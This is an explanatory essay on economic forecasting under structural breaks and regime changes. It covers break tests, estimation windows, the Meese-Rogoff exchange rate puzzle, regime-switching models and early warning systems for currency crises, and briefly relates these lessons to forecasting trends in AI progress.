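# What forecasting under regime change in markets teaches about predicting AI progress

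## What a change of regime does to a forecast

Economic forecasting estimates future output, prices, exchange rates and similar quantities, mostly from their own past values and those of related series. It works as long as the future resembles the data, but often the future differs. A government gives up defending its currency, years of weak growth follow a banking crisis, or inflation returns after decades of calm. Economists call such an event a structural break, meaning a lasting change in the process that generates a series, so that relations estimated on past data no longer hold. In the 1940s they already doubted whether equations estimated in peacetime could forecast employment during a war. Since then they have developed tests for breaks, ways to adjust forecasts after them, and a fairly clear account of which breaks make forecasts fail.

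### Models and how they break

A forecasting model is a rule, usually an equation, that turns known values into a forecast. Its parameters are the fixed numbers in the equation, which the forecaster estimates from past data. In a simple model of economic growth, growth next quarter might equal 1 plus 0.5 times growth this quarter, where 1 and 0.5 are the parameters. They imply average growth of 2 per cent, because under this equation an economy growing at 2 per cent keeps growing at that rate. A structural break occurs when the parameters of the true process change in a way the equation does not allow for.

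*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) points out that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the economy. If a forecaster knows that average growth fell in a certain year and adds a term to the equation that switches on in that year, the extended equation has constant parameters and suffers no break. But forecasters seldom know this, and Clements and Hendry observe that breaks are usually easier to understand in retrospect than when they happen.

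A break can change a series' average, its growth rate or its scatter around the average. In a level shift, which econometricians also call a location shift, the series moves to a new average, as when inflation that used to hover around 2 per cent starts to hover around 5. In a change of slope, the growth rate changes and the series bends away from its old path. A change of slope in the size of an economy is therefore a level shift in its growth rate. Scatter can change too. Hansen (2012), in his lectures *Structural Breaks*, estimates that the variance of the unexplained part of US growth fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards. A fall like this need not move the central forecast, but it makes the old range of uncertainty far too wide.

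A series may also move back and forth between recurring states, such as boom and recession, so that the past contains examples of what is coming. Economists describe this with a regime-switching model, which has a few hidden states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives US figures based on official recession dates. Growth averages 4.5 per cent a year in expansions and −1.2 per cent in recessions. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability 0.95, and a recession with probability 0.78. The best forecast of growth in the next quarter is therefore about 4.2 per cent a year if the economy is known to be expanding now, and roughly zero if it is known to be in recession.

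The forecaster cannot observe the state directly and has to infer it from noisy growth figures (the standard deviation within a state is 3.5 points). Suppose the economy was known to be expanding last quarter, and growth is now −1 per cent. By Bayes's rule and Hamilton's numbers, the probability of a recession rises from 5 per cent to about 15. It rises to about 40 after a second quarter at −1 per cent, and passes 50 only after a third. This forecaster knows both states and all the probabilities. Inference is harder when the economy enters a new kind of state, because there are no earlier examples to compare it with.

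### Scoring forecasts

An equation's fit to the data used to estimate it is a poor guide to how well it will forecast, because a modeller can always get a perfect fit by adding enough parameters, according to the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy*. An out-of-sample test instead judges a model on data that were not used to estimate it. Usually, the researcher picks a past date, estimates the model on the data up to then, forecasts the next value, records the error, then moves forward one period and repeats the process.

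Another textbook chapter, *Nonstationarity II*, does this for a model that forecasts US growth from past growth and the gap between long and short interest rates. The fitted equation's typical error was 2.39 percentage points on the data from 1981 to 2002. It rose modestly to 2.67 when the same equation forecast the 40 quarters from 2003 to 2012 one at a time. The forecasts tracked growth quite well apart from 2009.

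Forecasters usually summarize such errors with the root mean squared forecast error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2 but have a root mean squared error of about 2.6. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error (the bias) plus the variance of the errors around that average. A forecaster can therefore do badly by being consistently off to one side, or by being right on average but scattering widely. But Clements and Hendry show that, for forecasts several steps ahead, the root mean squared error can rank two models one way on the level of a series and the other way on its growth.

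An error of 2.67 points means little without something to compare it with. The standard benchmark is the no-change forecast, which sets the next value equal to the latest one; economists also call it the random walk forecast. It is surprisingly hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) cites a comparison by Schnaars, who extrapolated 98 series of annual consumer product sales up to five years ahead. No-change forecasts were as accurate as any of the five other methods. For a quantity that grows steadily, a fairer benchmark assumes that growth continues at its past average. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* applies this to 42 days of the Dow Jones share index in 1994. The no-change forecast had a root mean squared error of 62 points, and adding the average past drift reduced it to 54. Forecasting the average of past values, which is sensible for a series with a stable average, gave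 an error of 148.

A single accuracy score for a whole test period can be misleading when conditions change during that period. In *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, Giacomini and Rossi (2014) compare the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts with those from a survey of professional forecasters. The Federal Reserve was more accurate for most of the 1970s and 1980s, but the survey caught up during the 1990s and 2000s and at times did better.

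### Why a shifted average does the damage

Clements and Hendry argue that it is mostly a mistake to blame a failed forecast on a wrong model, and much later practice depends on their argument.

Every economic model is wrong. Suppose that growth depends on interest rates and the weather, but a forecaster's model leaves out the weather. As long as underlying conditions stay the same, good and bad harvests will average out as they did in the past data, and the model's estimate of average growth already includes their typical effect. Its forecasts will be less precise than those of a model that included the weather, but they will be right on average. Their errors will also be about as large as the model's errors on past data, so the forecaster knows roughly how large an error to expect.

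In the opposite case, the model is exactly right until the break. In the earlier equation, growth equals 1 plus 0.5 times the previous quarter's growth. If the 1 drops to 0.5, average growth falls from 2 per cent to 1. Leaving random shocks aside, actual growth goes 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on towards 1. Even when given the true latest figure every quarter, the old equation forecasts half a point too high each time, because it still adds 1 when the correct figure is now 0.5. The error persists unless the forecaster re-estimates the parameters. Clements and Hendry find the same fault in every model that pulls a series back towards an estimated average, which includes most standard macroeconomic models. After the true average moves, these models pull towards the wrong value, so the errors are all in the same direction.

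Other breaks can be almost harmless by comparison. If the 0.5 in the equation changes but average growth stays at 2 per cent, the forecasts become less precise but not systematically too high or too low. Clements and Hendry note that such shifts are hard even to detect, though they can still matter to a government that uses the equation to choose a policy.

The no-change forecast recovers quickly from the same break because it contains no estimate of the old average. Its misses are 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and soon they are negligible. In quiet times, though, it is noisier than the correct equation. If random shocks typically move growth by half a point, the root mean squared error before the break is 0.50 for the equation and 0.58 for the no-change forecast. Some quarters after the break, the no-change forecast's error is still 0.58, while the equation's has risen to 0.71. A method with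 no economics in it can therefore beat a good model. Robust forecasts are based on this idea. They are built to get back on track soon after a break without identifying it first, and economists have tried them on British productivity after 2008.

### When the growth rate changes

With a change of slope the errors do not settle at a constant size. They grow. Take a quantity that has doubled every seven months for years and then starts to double every four. Someone who goes on extrapolating the old trend from the date of the change will see this, with the quantity set to 1 on that date:

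| Months after the change | Old trend (doubling in 7 months) | Actual (doubling in 4 months) | Actual ÷ old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 64 | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35 | 512 | 14.5 |

If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, a year contains 12/4 doublings instead of 12/7. That is about 1.3 more, so the actual value ends the year at roughly 2.4 times the old trend's forecast. This ratio doubles about every nine months. For the first few months the gap is small enough to pass for ordinary scatter, which is unfortunate because that is when the forecast would be easiest to correct.

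A forecaster who re-estimates the trend every month will do better than this, but how much better depends on the stretch of data used. An expanding window uses all past data, while a rolling window uses only the most recent stretch of fixed length. Suppose the quantity grew at the old pace for five years and at the new pace for one, and the forecaster fits a trend line to the monthly figures. The expanding window gives a doubling time of about 6.6 months, so a full year of faster growth has hardly shifted the estimate. A two-year rolling window gives about 5.1 months, and a one-year window gives the correct four.

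The one-year window looks like the obvious choice only because the example has no noise. If each monthly figure has a random error of the same typical size, the slope estimate is about thirteen times as uncertain with one year of data as with six. A forecaster who always uses one year will report many trend changes that never happened.

Even when the date of a break is known, discarding all the data from before it is often a mistake, as *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proves. Suppose a series varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the average jumped five observations ago. Estimating the new average from those five values alone gives an expected squared error of 0.20. Including the five values before them halves the error from noise to 0.10, but it also introduces a bias of half the jump, and the square of that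 bias adds to the error. If the jump was 0.5, the total error falls to 0.16. If it was 2, the total rises to 1.10. Old data are generally worth keeping when the break was small or recent, or when the series was less noisy before it than after.

Pesaran and Timmermann recognize that in practice forecasters have only a rough idea of a break's date and size. They suggest, among other things, averaging forecasts made from windows of many different lengths, which avoids having to date the break. Hansen writes that no good theory exists of how to forecast in the presence of breaks, and that estimating the date and using only the data after it seems to work as well as anything more complicated. Giacomini and Rossi are more pessimistic about that simple rule. They read the evidence as showing that finding a break and then modelling it has not forecast well in practice. The estimated date may be wrong,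 and few observations are left for estimating the new parameters, which are partly why a model that ignores the break can forecast better.

### Testing for a break

The classic test is due to the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. It applies when the researcher has a particular date in mind, say the start of a war. Fit the model once to the whole record and add up the squared errors; call the sum S. Then fit it separately to the data before and after the date, which gives sums S₁ and S₂. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than luck would produce. With n observations and k parameters, the statistic is

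F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

The numerator is the improvement per extra parameter, and the denominator is the remaining noise. Suppose there are 104 quarterly observations and two parameters, S is 109, and S₁ and S₂ add to 100. Then F is 4.5 divided by 1, or 4.5. If nothing had changed, F would exceed about 3 only one time in twenty, so the researcher would conclude that the parameters had changed.

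That conclusion holds only if the researcher chose the date without looking at the series. Usually someone has noticed a kink in a graph and then tested at the kink. The test should then account for the search by computing F for every date in a range and taking the largest, which econometricians call sup-F. The largest of seventy-odd values will be high by chance even in a series that never changed, so the threshold has to be higher. Standard statistical theory does not supply the new threshold, because the date of the break has no meaning if there was no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) solved this problem, and a corrigendum of the same title (Andrews, 2003) contains a more accurate table of thresholds. For two parameters, the five per cent threshold for F is about 3.0 when the only candidate is the midpoint of the sample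 and about 5.9 when the search covers the middle 70 per cent of dates. The F of 4.5 in the example is therefore significant if the date was chosen beforehand, but not if it is the largest value from a search.

Even a long record can leave it unclear whether a break occurred. In the US growth model of *Nonstationarity II*, the sup-F statistic is 6.65, above the one per cent threshold of 6.02, with the peak in the last quarter of 1980. Hansen tests a similar model on about fifty years of quarterly data and finds the peak in the same quarter. His result also just clears the one per cent threshold, but he warns that the standard thresholds give far too many false alarms in small samples. When he simulates data with no break, a result as strong as his turns up more than one time in ten, so the evidence for a break mostly disappears. The date is also uncertain. One method puts the break between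 1979 and 1982, and a more cautious one gives a range from 1981 to 2011.

All of these tests are weakest just after a break, when only a few observations come from the new process. S₂ then covers a handful of points, and a real change is hard to tell from chance variation. For this reason Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15 per cent of the sample out of the search, though he remarks that the end of the sample is the critical period for forecasting. In the doubling example, with five years of monthly data before the change, the break date does not enter the search until about eleven months later. By then the old trend's forecast is too low by a factor of 2.3.

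*Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample* (McCracken, 2012) shows that a Chow test can still detect a level shift near the end of the record if the researcher tests at a date close to the true one. In its simulations, however, the test loses power as the break approaches the last observation, and it sometimes needs a large sample to have reasonable power. The paper also examines a test that uses only the forecasts, checking whether their average error differs from zero. A forecaster can do a crude version by hand. If misses are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, eight in a row will fall on the same side by luck about once in 128 tries. A forecaster who sees such a run has good reason to suspect that the average has shifted well before sup-F can confirm it, though with quarterly data eight misses take two years to observe.

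People who forecast AI work with series of this kind, such as the computing power used to train models or the length of the tasks that models can complete. Most of these series are only a few years long, and they grow exponentially, so a change of slope soon causes a large forecast error. Clements and Hendry list technological change as one cause of breaks. When measured AI abilities appeared to start growing faster in 2024, forecasters had to decide how much of the older data to keep while they had very few points from after the change.

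## Exchange rates: economic models against the no-change forecast

The major currencies began to float against one another in March 1973, after decades in which governments held their rates nearly fixed. Within a few years economists had models that explained the new movements well, at least on the data used to estimate the models. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested these models out of sample, and none reliably beat the no-change forecast. Economists call this the Meese-Rogoff puzzle and still disagree about how much of it remains.

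### The 1983 test

All three of the models they tested treat an exchange rate as the relative price of two moneys. If the US money supply grows faster than Germany's, the dollar should lose value against the mark. If US output grows faster, people need more dollars for their purchases and the dollar should gain. With s as the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, the general equation is

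s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅TB + a₆TB* + u

Here m is the logarithm of the money supply, y the logarithm of real income, r the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation, TB the cumulated trade balance and u the unexplained part. An asterisk marks the foreign country. The flexible-price model of Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson assumes that prices adjust at once, so that a currency always buys the same amount at home and abroad, and it drops the inflation and trade balance terms. Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel's model lets prices adjust slowly and keeps the inflation term. Peter Hooper and John Morton's model also keeps the trade balances.

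Meese and Rogoff applied the models to the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, and to a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. They estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and then again every month until June 1981, each time forecasting one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They called this "rolling regressions", but they never dropped old data, so today it would be called an expanding window.

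They also gave the models a large advantage. Forecasting next year's exchange rate with such an equation would first require forecasts of next year's money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff used the actual later values instead, so nobody could blame a failure on poor forecasts of the predictors.

The models still failed to beat the no-change forecast. The table gives root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent, for a version that uses price levels instead of money supplies. Meese and Rogoff tried this version because US demand for money had become erratic. The version with money supplies did no better.

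| Dollar against | Months ahead | No-change | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
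| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The no-change forecast was inaccurate. It typically missed the yen a year ahead by 18 per cent, too much to be of much use to an exporter. But no economic model in the table was more accurate.

Purely statistical methods did little better. Meese and Rogoff tried six that used only the exchange rate's own past, and a vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from past values of all of them. They also tried the forward rate, the price at which banks agree today to exchange currencies on a later date. A weighted combination of all seven forecasts in their main comparison never beat the no-change forecast. Some combinations of two forecasts beat it at one month, but none did so for more than one exchange rate. A few individual models also beat it in isolated cases. The Hooper-Morton model, for instance, did so by 2 percentage points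 for the trade-weighted dollar at twelve months. With so many variants tested, a few such wins would be expected by chance.

The models' average error was generally much smaller than the typical size of an error, so their forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. A single uncorrected level shift would push the errors to one side, so it does not seem to explain them. The lack of consistent bias depends on a correction by Meese and Rogoff, which adjusted each model's next forecast for part of its latest error. Without the correction, the economic models did much worse, especially one month ahead, and their forecasts drifted steadily away from the actual exchange rates.

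### Why the models failed

Economic models may have lost to the no-change forecast because a few years of monthly data are too little to estimate so many coefficients accurately, even if a model has the right form. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, tested this by taking a range of plausible values for the main coefficients from research on money demand and on how fast prices converge between countries, instead of estimating them. They searched through the combinations, and none beat the no-change forecast at horizons under a year. Beyond two years, the models did seem to forecast better, a result that later researchers took up.

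A structural break is another possible explanation. The 1970s brought two oil shocks, shifts in world trade and several changes of monetary policy, any of which could have moved the coefficients. Meese and Rogoff thought this plausible but insufficient. Unstable coefficients make a model worse, but they do not by themselves explain why the no-change forecast should win. The one remedy they tried for instability, which did not help, was to weight past months in a purely statistical model by powers of 0.95, so that an observation counted half as much after about thirteen months.

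In *Was It Real?* (1985), the same two economists retested the models with data up to 1984 and found that they did "somewhat less badly". Some now beat the no-change forecast, but the gain came near statistical significance only for the dollar against the yen.

In the older flexible-price models, higher inflation weakens a currency. But if the central bank has a firm inflation target, higher inflation leads investors to expect higher interest rates, which strengthens the currency. *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* (Engel, Mark and West, 2008) makes this point in defence of newer models. This also implies that the effect of inflation on an exchange rate can change sign when a central bank changes its policy, which is a reason to expect unstable coefficients. An equation estimated across such a change would average two opposite effects.

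Their main argument is different, and it does not involve breaks. It rests on a theorem that Charles Engel and Kenneth West published in 2005, which shows that a correct model can imply an exchange rate that moves almost at random. In the standard models today's rate depends partly on current economic conditions, x, and partly on what people expect the rate to be next period:

s(t) = (1 − b) x(t) + b × expected s(t+1)

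Today's exchange rate depends partly on the rate expected next period, weighted by a discount factor b between 0 and 1. That rate depends in turn on the one after it, and so on, so today's rate is a weighted sum of all expected future conditions. When b is close to 1, nearly all the weight falls on the distant future. The rate then already reflects what people can foresee, so it moves almost only when they learn something new.

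Engel and his co-authors give an example in which x might be the relative money supply. Each period's change in x equals φ times the previous change plus a random shock ε. The exchange rate then changes by

Δs(t) = [φ(1 − b) / (1 − bφ)] × Δx(t−1) + [1 / (1 − bφ)] × ε(t)

If φ is 0.5, a quarter of the variance in x's changes is predictable one period ahead. If b is also 0.5, the coefficient on the last change in x is 0.33, and a forecaster who knows the model exactly can predict about 8 per cent of the variance in the exchange rate's changes. If b is 0.97, the coefficient falls to 0.03 and the predictable share to about 0.03 per cent. A few decades of data would not be enough to distinguish such a series from a random walk. The theorem requires at least some of the economic conditions to change in lasting ways, and most measured ones do.

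Discounting is a good explanation of why genuine forecasts fail, but the 1983 test did not require genuine forecasts, because it gave the models the actual later money supplies and interest rates. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, argues that discounting cannot explain a poor fit in that case, because the interest rates in the equation already contain the market's expectations. The poor fit must have another cause, such as unstable coefficients or a wrong model.

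Engel and colleagues reply that the 1983 procedure is arbitrary. If s = x + u, then s = ⅔s + ⅓(x + u) is equally true. If we then use the actual later values on the right-hand side, which now includes s itself, the error shrinks to a third of its size although the theory has not changed. Rogoff calls this a "potential pitfall" that most studies avoid, and he seems right on this point, since no one would deliberately put the exchange rate among its own predictors. Using the forward rate instead is subtler but nearly the same, because forward and current rates move almost one for one. So the theorem accounts for much of the difficulty of forecasting currencies, but it leaves the original puzzle largely unsolved.

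### Two hidden states

If economic models forecast exchange rates poorly because regimes change, a model that allows for those changes might do better. The dollar's long swings were a reason to try one. Between the beginning of 1977 and the end of 1979, the mark gained 33 per cent against the dollar. The dollar then rose for five years, by which time the mark, the franc and the pound had lost roughly 45 to 60 per cent of their dollar value. From early 1985 it fell almost as far as it had risen.

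Engel and Hamilton (1989), in *Long Swings in the Exchange Rate*, fitted a regime-switching model with two states to quarterly data from 1973 to early 1988. Six numbers describe a currency, namely each state's average change, its scatter and the chance of staying in it, and the data determine all of them. Nothing in the method forces the states to be long-lived, but they came out that way:

| Currency | Average quarterly change, state 1 | Average quarterly change, state 2 | Chance of staying in state 1 | Chance of staying in state 2 |
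|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | +4.0% | −1.2% | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Franc | +3.3% | −2.7% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pound | +2.6% | −3.8% | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The expected length of a state is 1 divided by the chance of leaving it each quarter, which for the pound gives about 14 quarters of rise and 12 of fall. If the pound is known to be in its rising state, the model forecasts a gain of 0.927 × 2.6 − 0.073 × 3.8, or about 2.2 per cent, for the next quarter. The forecast for the fourth quarter ahead is only 1.2 per cent, because the state may well have changed by then. As with recessions, the forecaster has to infer the current state from noisy changes, which here scatter by 4 points or more a quarter.

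Engel and Hamilton tested the model out of sample by re-estimating it on data up to the end of 1983, before the dollar's major reversal, and forecasting from 1984 to early 1988. They compared it with a random walk with drift, which extrapolates the average past change. One quarter ahead, the model's mean squared error was lower by 8 per cent for the mark, 11 per cent for the franc and 17 per cent for the pound. Four quarters ahead, it was lower only for the pound, by 7 per cent.

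They acknowledge that the no-change forecast beat both methods significantly over the same years, but argue that this result is itself evidence of a break. If the average change before 1984 differed from the average change after it, the currency did not follow a single random walk throughout, and a model of switching states describes the record better. This is a reasonable claim about history, but a forecaster in 1984 would still have done better with the no-change forecast.

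The markets did not forecast the swings either. From 1980 to 1984 the forward rate generally implied that the dollar was about to fall, but the dollar kept rising. One defence of the traders, which economists call the peso problem, is that people may rationally allow for a rare, large event that happens not to occur in the sample, so their forecasts look wrong on average. Engel and Hamilton estimated that when the dollar was in its rising state against the mark, the chance of that state ending was about 7 per cent a quarter, so the sensible forecast was still a 0.8 per cent fall in the mark.

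The traders could have been right to allow for a third state that never occurred in the data, but in that state the dollar would have had to fall 40 per cent against the mark and 160 per cent against the pound in a single quarter, measured in logarithms. The evidence against the traders is stronger for the pound than for the mark. The 95 per cent range for the mark's expected change runs from a fall of 3.4 per cent to a rise of 1.8 per cent, so traders who expected the dollar to weaken against the mark were not clearly wrong.

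Engel (1994), in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. He fitted the model, in which the next state depends only on the present one, to 18 exchange rates using data up to early 1986. It described 13 of them well, all between countries that are not close neighbours, and he used it to forecast those 13 for the next five years. At four quarters ahead, the no-change forecast had the lowest mean squared error for nine of the 13, the switching model for three, and a random walk with drift for one.

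The margins varied widely by currency. The square roots of Engel's figures give a typical four-quarter error on the dollar against the mark of 11.7 per cent for the switching model and 13.1 per cent for the no-change forecast. On the dollar against the lira, the errors were 17.7 and 10.6 per cent respectively. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only for the lira.

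The switching model looked better at predicting direction. It got the sign of the next quarter's change right in 147 of 260 cases, which would happen by luck less than 2 per cent of the time if the cases were independent. They were not, because the 13 rates involve only eight currencies, so seven of the rates determine the other six. If the evidence is equivalent to 140 independent forecasts, the chance of matching that success rate by luck rises to about 6 per cent. Rates that share the dollar also tend to move together, which weakens the result further. At two and four quarters ahead, the model got the direction right only slightly more than half the time.

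Engel's explanation for the model's poor forecasts was that exchange rates may have entered a new state. In early 1987, about a year after his estimation data ended, the large economies agreed in the Louvre Accord to stabilize their currencies. If this brought in a calm state with little drift, the estimation data contained no example of it, and the model could only classify the new data as one of the two old states. Engel suggested that adding a third state might help, but nobody can estimate how a state behaves before it has occurred.

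### Predictors that work for a while

The search for better predictors has continued, with some success. Rossi (2013) reviewed the studies in *Exchange Rate Predictability* and re-ran many of the tests on new data. Her answer to whether exchange rates are predictable is "it depends". Linear models with few estimated coefficients do best, and the no-change forecast is the hardest benchmark to beat.

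The old predictors have mostly done badly. Neither price levels nor the monetary models of the 1970s have any record of success at horizons shorter than two or three years. Two newer groups of predictors look more promising. The first comes from the Taylor rule, a formula in which central banks raise interest rates when inflation exceeds its target or output exceeds the economy's capacity. A simple version forecasts the change in the exchange rate from the differences in inflation and spare capacity between the two countries. The second group uses measures of a country's external position, meaning its foreign assets, debts and trade. A country with a large imbalance can correct part of it through a fall in its currency, which reduces its debts relative to its assets abroad.

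Rossi reports that Tanya Molodtsova and David Papell used Taylor rules to beat the no-change forecast significantly for between four and seven of twelve currencies, depending on details such as how they measured spare capacity. Other economists have questioned how robust this result is. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list seven papers that report superior forecasts from Taylor rules, but five of these were written or co-written by at least one of the three. Rossi's own tests also favoured the Taylor rule at short horizons, so the evidence does not come only from its proponents.

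Prices of raw materials help forecast the currencies of countries that export them, such as Australia, Canada and New Zealand, though the result depends on the frequency of the data. Rossi and her co-authors found significant forecasting power in daily data but not in quarterly data. Part of the reason may be that exchange rates and commodity prices react to the same news on the same day, so commodity prices explain exchange rate movements better than they predict them.

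Rossi found no predictor, model or test that did well across all countries and periods. Predictability, when it appears, is limited to some currencies and short stretches. This fits her earlier work, which rejected the hypothesis that the monetary model's coefficients were both constant and zero. The predictors may have been informative only at some times, which an average over decades would hide.

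Economic models long seemed most likely to beat the no-change forecast when predicting several years ahead. Nelson Mark reported in 1995 that monetary models did so at three to four years, but several economists then challenged the statistics behind the claim. Engel and colleagues got better results by estimating many countries together and looking sixteen quarters ahead, though they warned that this success, too, might not last. Rogoff, who thought things would look pretty good if one could call the glass "10 percent full", noted that their models did much less well against the plain no-change forecast than against a random walk with drift.

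Exchange-rate predictability is hard to test at long horizons because the data contain few independent observations. Twenty years of monthly data contain 181 overlapping five-year changes but only four that do not overlap. If the predictor also moves slowly, ordinary tests tend to show a relationship where none exists. Engel and Wu (2023) found that apparent predictability at long horizons mostly disappeared once they corrected for the small sample.

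The newest broad survey, Jackson and Magkonis (2024), is more favourable to the models. It takes 8,413 forecast errors from individual studies and divides each by the error of its benchmark, so a ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate. It finds that models do beat their benchmarks under some conditions. Published results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, since an economist whose new predictor fails has less reason to write a paper about it.

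### Testing forecasts when performance changes

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The usual test, by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, averages the difference between two methods' squared errors across periods and compares that average with its standard error. Todd Clark and Kenneth West argued that this is unfair to the economic model, because errors in estimating its coefficients make its forecasts worse, while the no-change forecast estimates nothing. Their test adjusts for this by subtracting the average square of the model's predicted changes from its mean squared error. If the model's mean squared error is 101 and the average square of its predicted changes is 4, its adjusted score is 97, compared with a mean squared error of 100 for the no-change forecast.

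The Clark-West test can find significant predictability in a model whose actual forecasts were less accurate than the no-change forecast. Rogoff pointed to such cases in the tables of Engel and his co-authors. Both results can be correct, because the test measures whether the predictor carries any information, while a currency trader wants to know whether the model's forecast was more accurate.

Both tests also average over the whole period, which is a problem if performance changes over time. Rossi has pointed out that a break in parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance, so comparing the methods before and after structural breaks may not solve this problem.

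To see why it is not sufficient, suppose two models both leave out the oil price. If oil starts to matter twice as much for a currency, the true process has changed, and both models get worse. If oil is unrelated to the predictors they use, they get worse by the same amount, so the better model remains more accurate.

A model that beat the no-change forecast can start losing to it even if the link between interest rates and the currency never changes. Suppose a currency's quarterly change always equals 0.5 times the interest-rate gap between two countries, plus noise, and the gap averages zero. A model has the 0.5 right but wrongly adds a constant of 0.5, so its mean squared error is always 0.25 above the unavoidable error from noise. The no-change forecast ignores the gap, which adds 0.25 times the gap's variance to its error. When the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, that increase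 is 1, and the model's error is lower by 0.75. If interest rates later settle close together and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the increase is only 0.06, and the model's error is higher by 0.19.

Evaluators should therefore test the relative performance itself. Giacomini and Rossi average the difference in squared errors over a rolling window, divide it by its standard error and track the result through time. As with sup-F, searching for the largest value requires a higher threshold. In the example, if the two periods are equally long, the full-sample average favours the model by 0.28, although the model is worse throughout the second half. A rolling average would be centred on the true difference in each half whenever its window lies within that half.

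Such gains are hard to detect because exchange rates are so noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points a quarter, which is less than in the dollar's rates against the main European currencies in the 1980s, the quarterly difference in squared errors between the model and the no-change forecast has a standard deviation of about 11. It would then take about 900 quarters, or 225 years, for an average gain of 0.75 to be two standard errors above zero.

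## Warning systems for currency crises, before and after 1997

Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997, and within months the Korean won and the Indonesian rupiah had also collapsed. Output fell the next year by 7 per cent in Korea, 8 per cent in Thailand and 15 per cent in Indonesia, according to Berg and Pattillo's *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (2000). A model that tracks ordinary exchange rate movements but misses the crash is of little use to people in such a country. Economists have therefore tried to forecast the crashes themselves, with models called early warning systems. Several of these were built before the Asian crisis, so it was a fair test of them.

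A country's vulnerability to a currency crisis may be visible well beforehand, even if the date of the crisis is close to unpredictable. Exchange rates already reflect what people can foresee, so a crash that everyone expected next month would happen today. But Berg and Pattillo (1999) argue in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* that a country may be weak enough for an attack to succeed without being certain to suffer one. Most early warning systems look for this weakness, to identify countries at risk of a crisis in the following year or two.

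### The signals method

The best-known system comes from Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998). It tracks a list of monthly statistics and treats an extreme value in any of them as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

The method first defines a crisis, using an index for each country that combines the monthly percentage falls in its currency and in its central bank's foreign reserves, weighted so that both parts vary equally. A crisis occurs when the index rises more than three standard deviations above its average. Because the index includes reserves, an attack can count even if the government defeated it by selling dollars. But the index leaves out interest rates, the other main way to defend a currency. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) mentions two attacks that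 governments repelled by raising interest rates sharply, on the Argentine peso in 1995 and the Hong Kong dollar in 1997.

The fifteen indicators include exports, reserves, bank credit, share prices and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price levels, which shows whether a currency is overvalued). The method compares each indicator with the country's own history. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, a signal occurs whenever credit growth is in the top fifth of that country's values. The percentile is the same for every country, but the corresponding growth rate might be 15 per cent in a calm economy and 60 per cent in a volatile one.

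To choose the percentile, the researcher sorts all past months into four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is the share of quiet months with a false signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one:

[B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

An indicator that signals at random scores about 1, and lower is better. The method picks the percentile with the lowest ratio.

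When Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the system for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, the real exchange rate did best, with a ratio of 0.25. The growth of the money supply relative to reserves scored 0.39 and exports 0.60. Share prices scored 1.59, so they signalled more often in quiet times than before crises. Berg and Pattillo judged eight of the fifteen indicators informative, while the original study had found twelve in a slightly different sample. They could not reproduce 14 of the original study's 76 crises, possibly because the official data had been revised.

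Kaminsky later combined the signals into one score, weighting each indicator by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio, so the real exchange rate gets a weight of 4 and exports about 1.7. The probability of a crisis at a given score is how often a crisis followed that score in the past.

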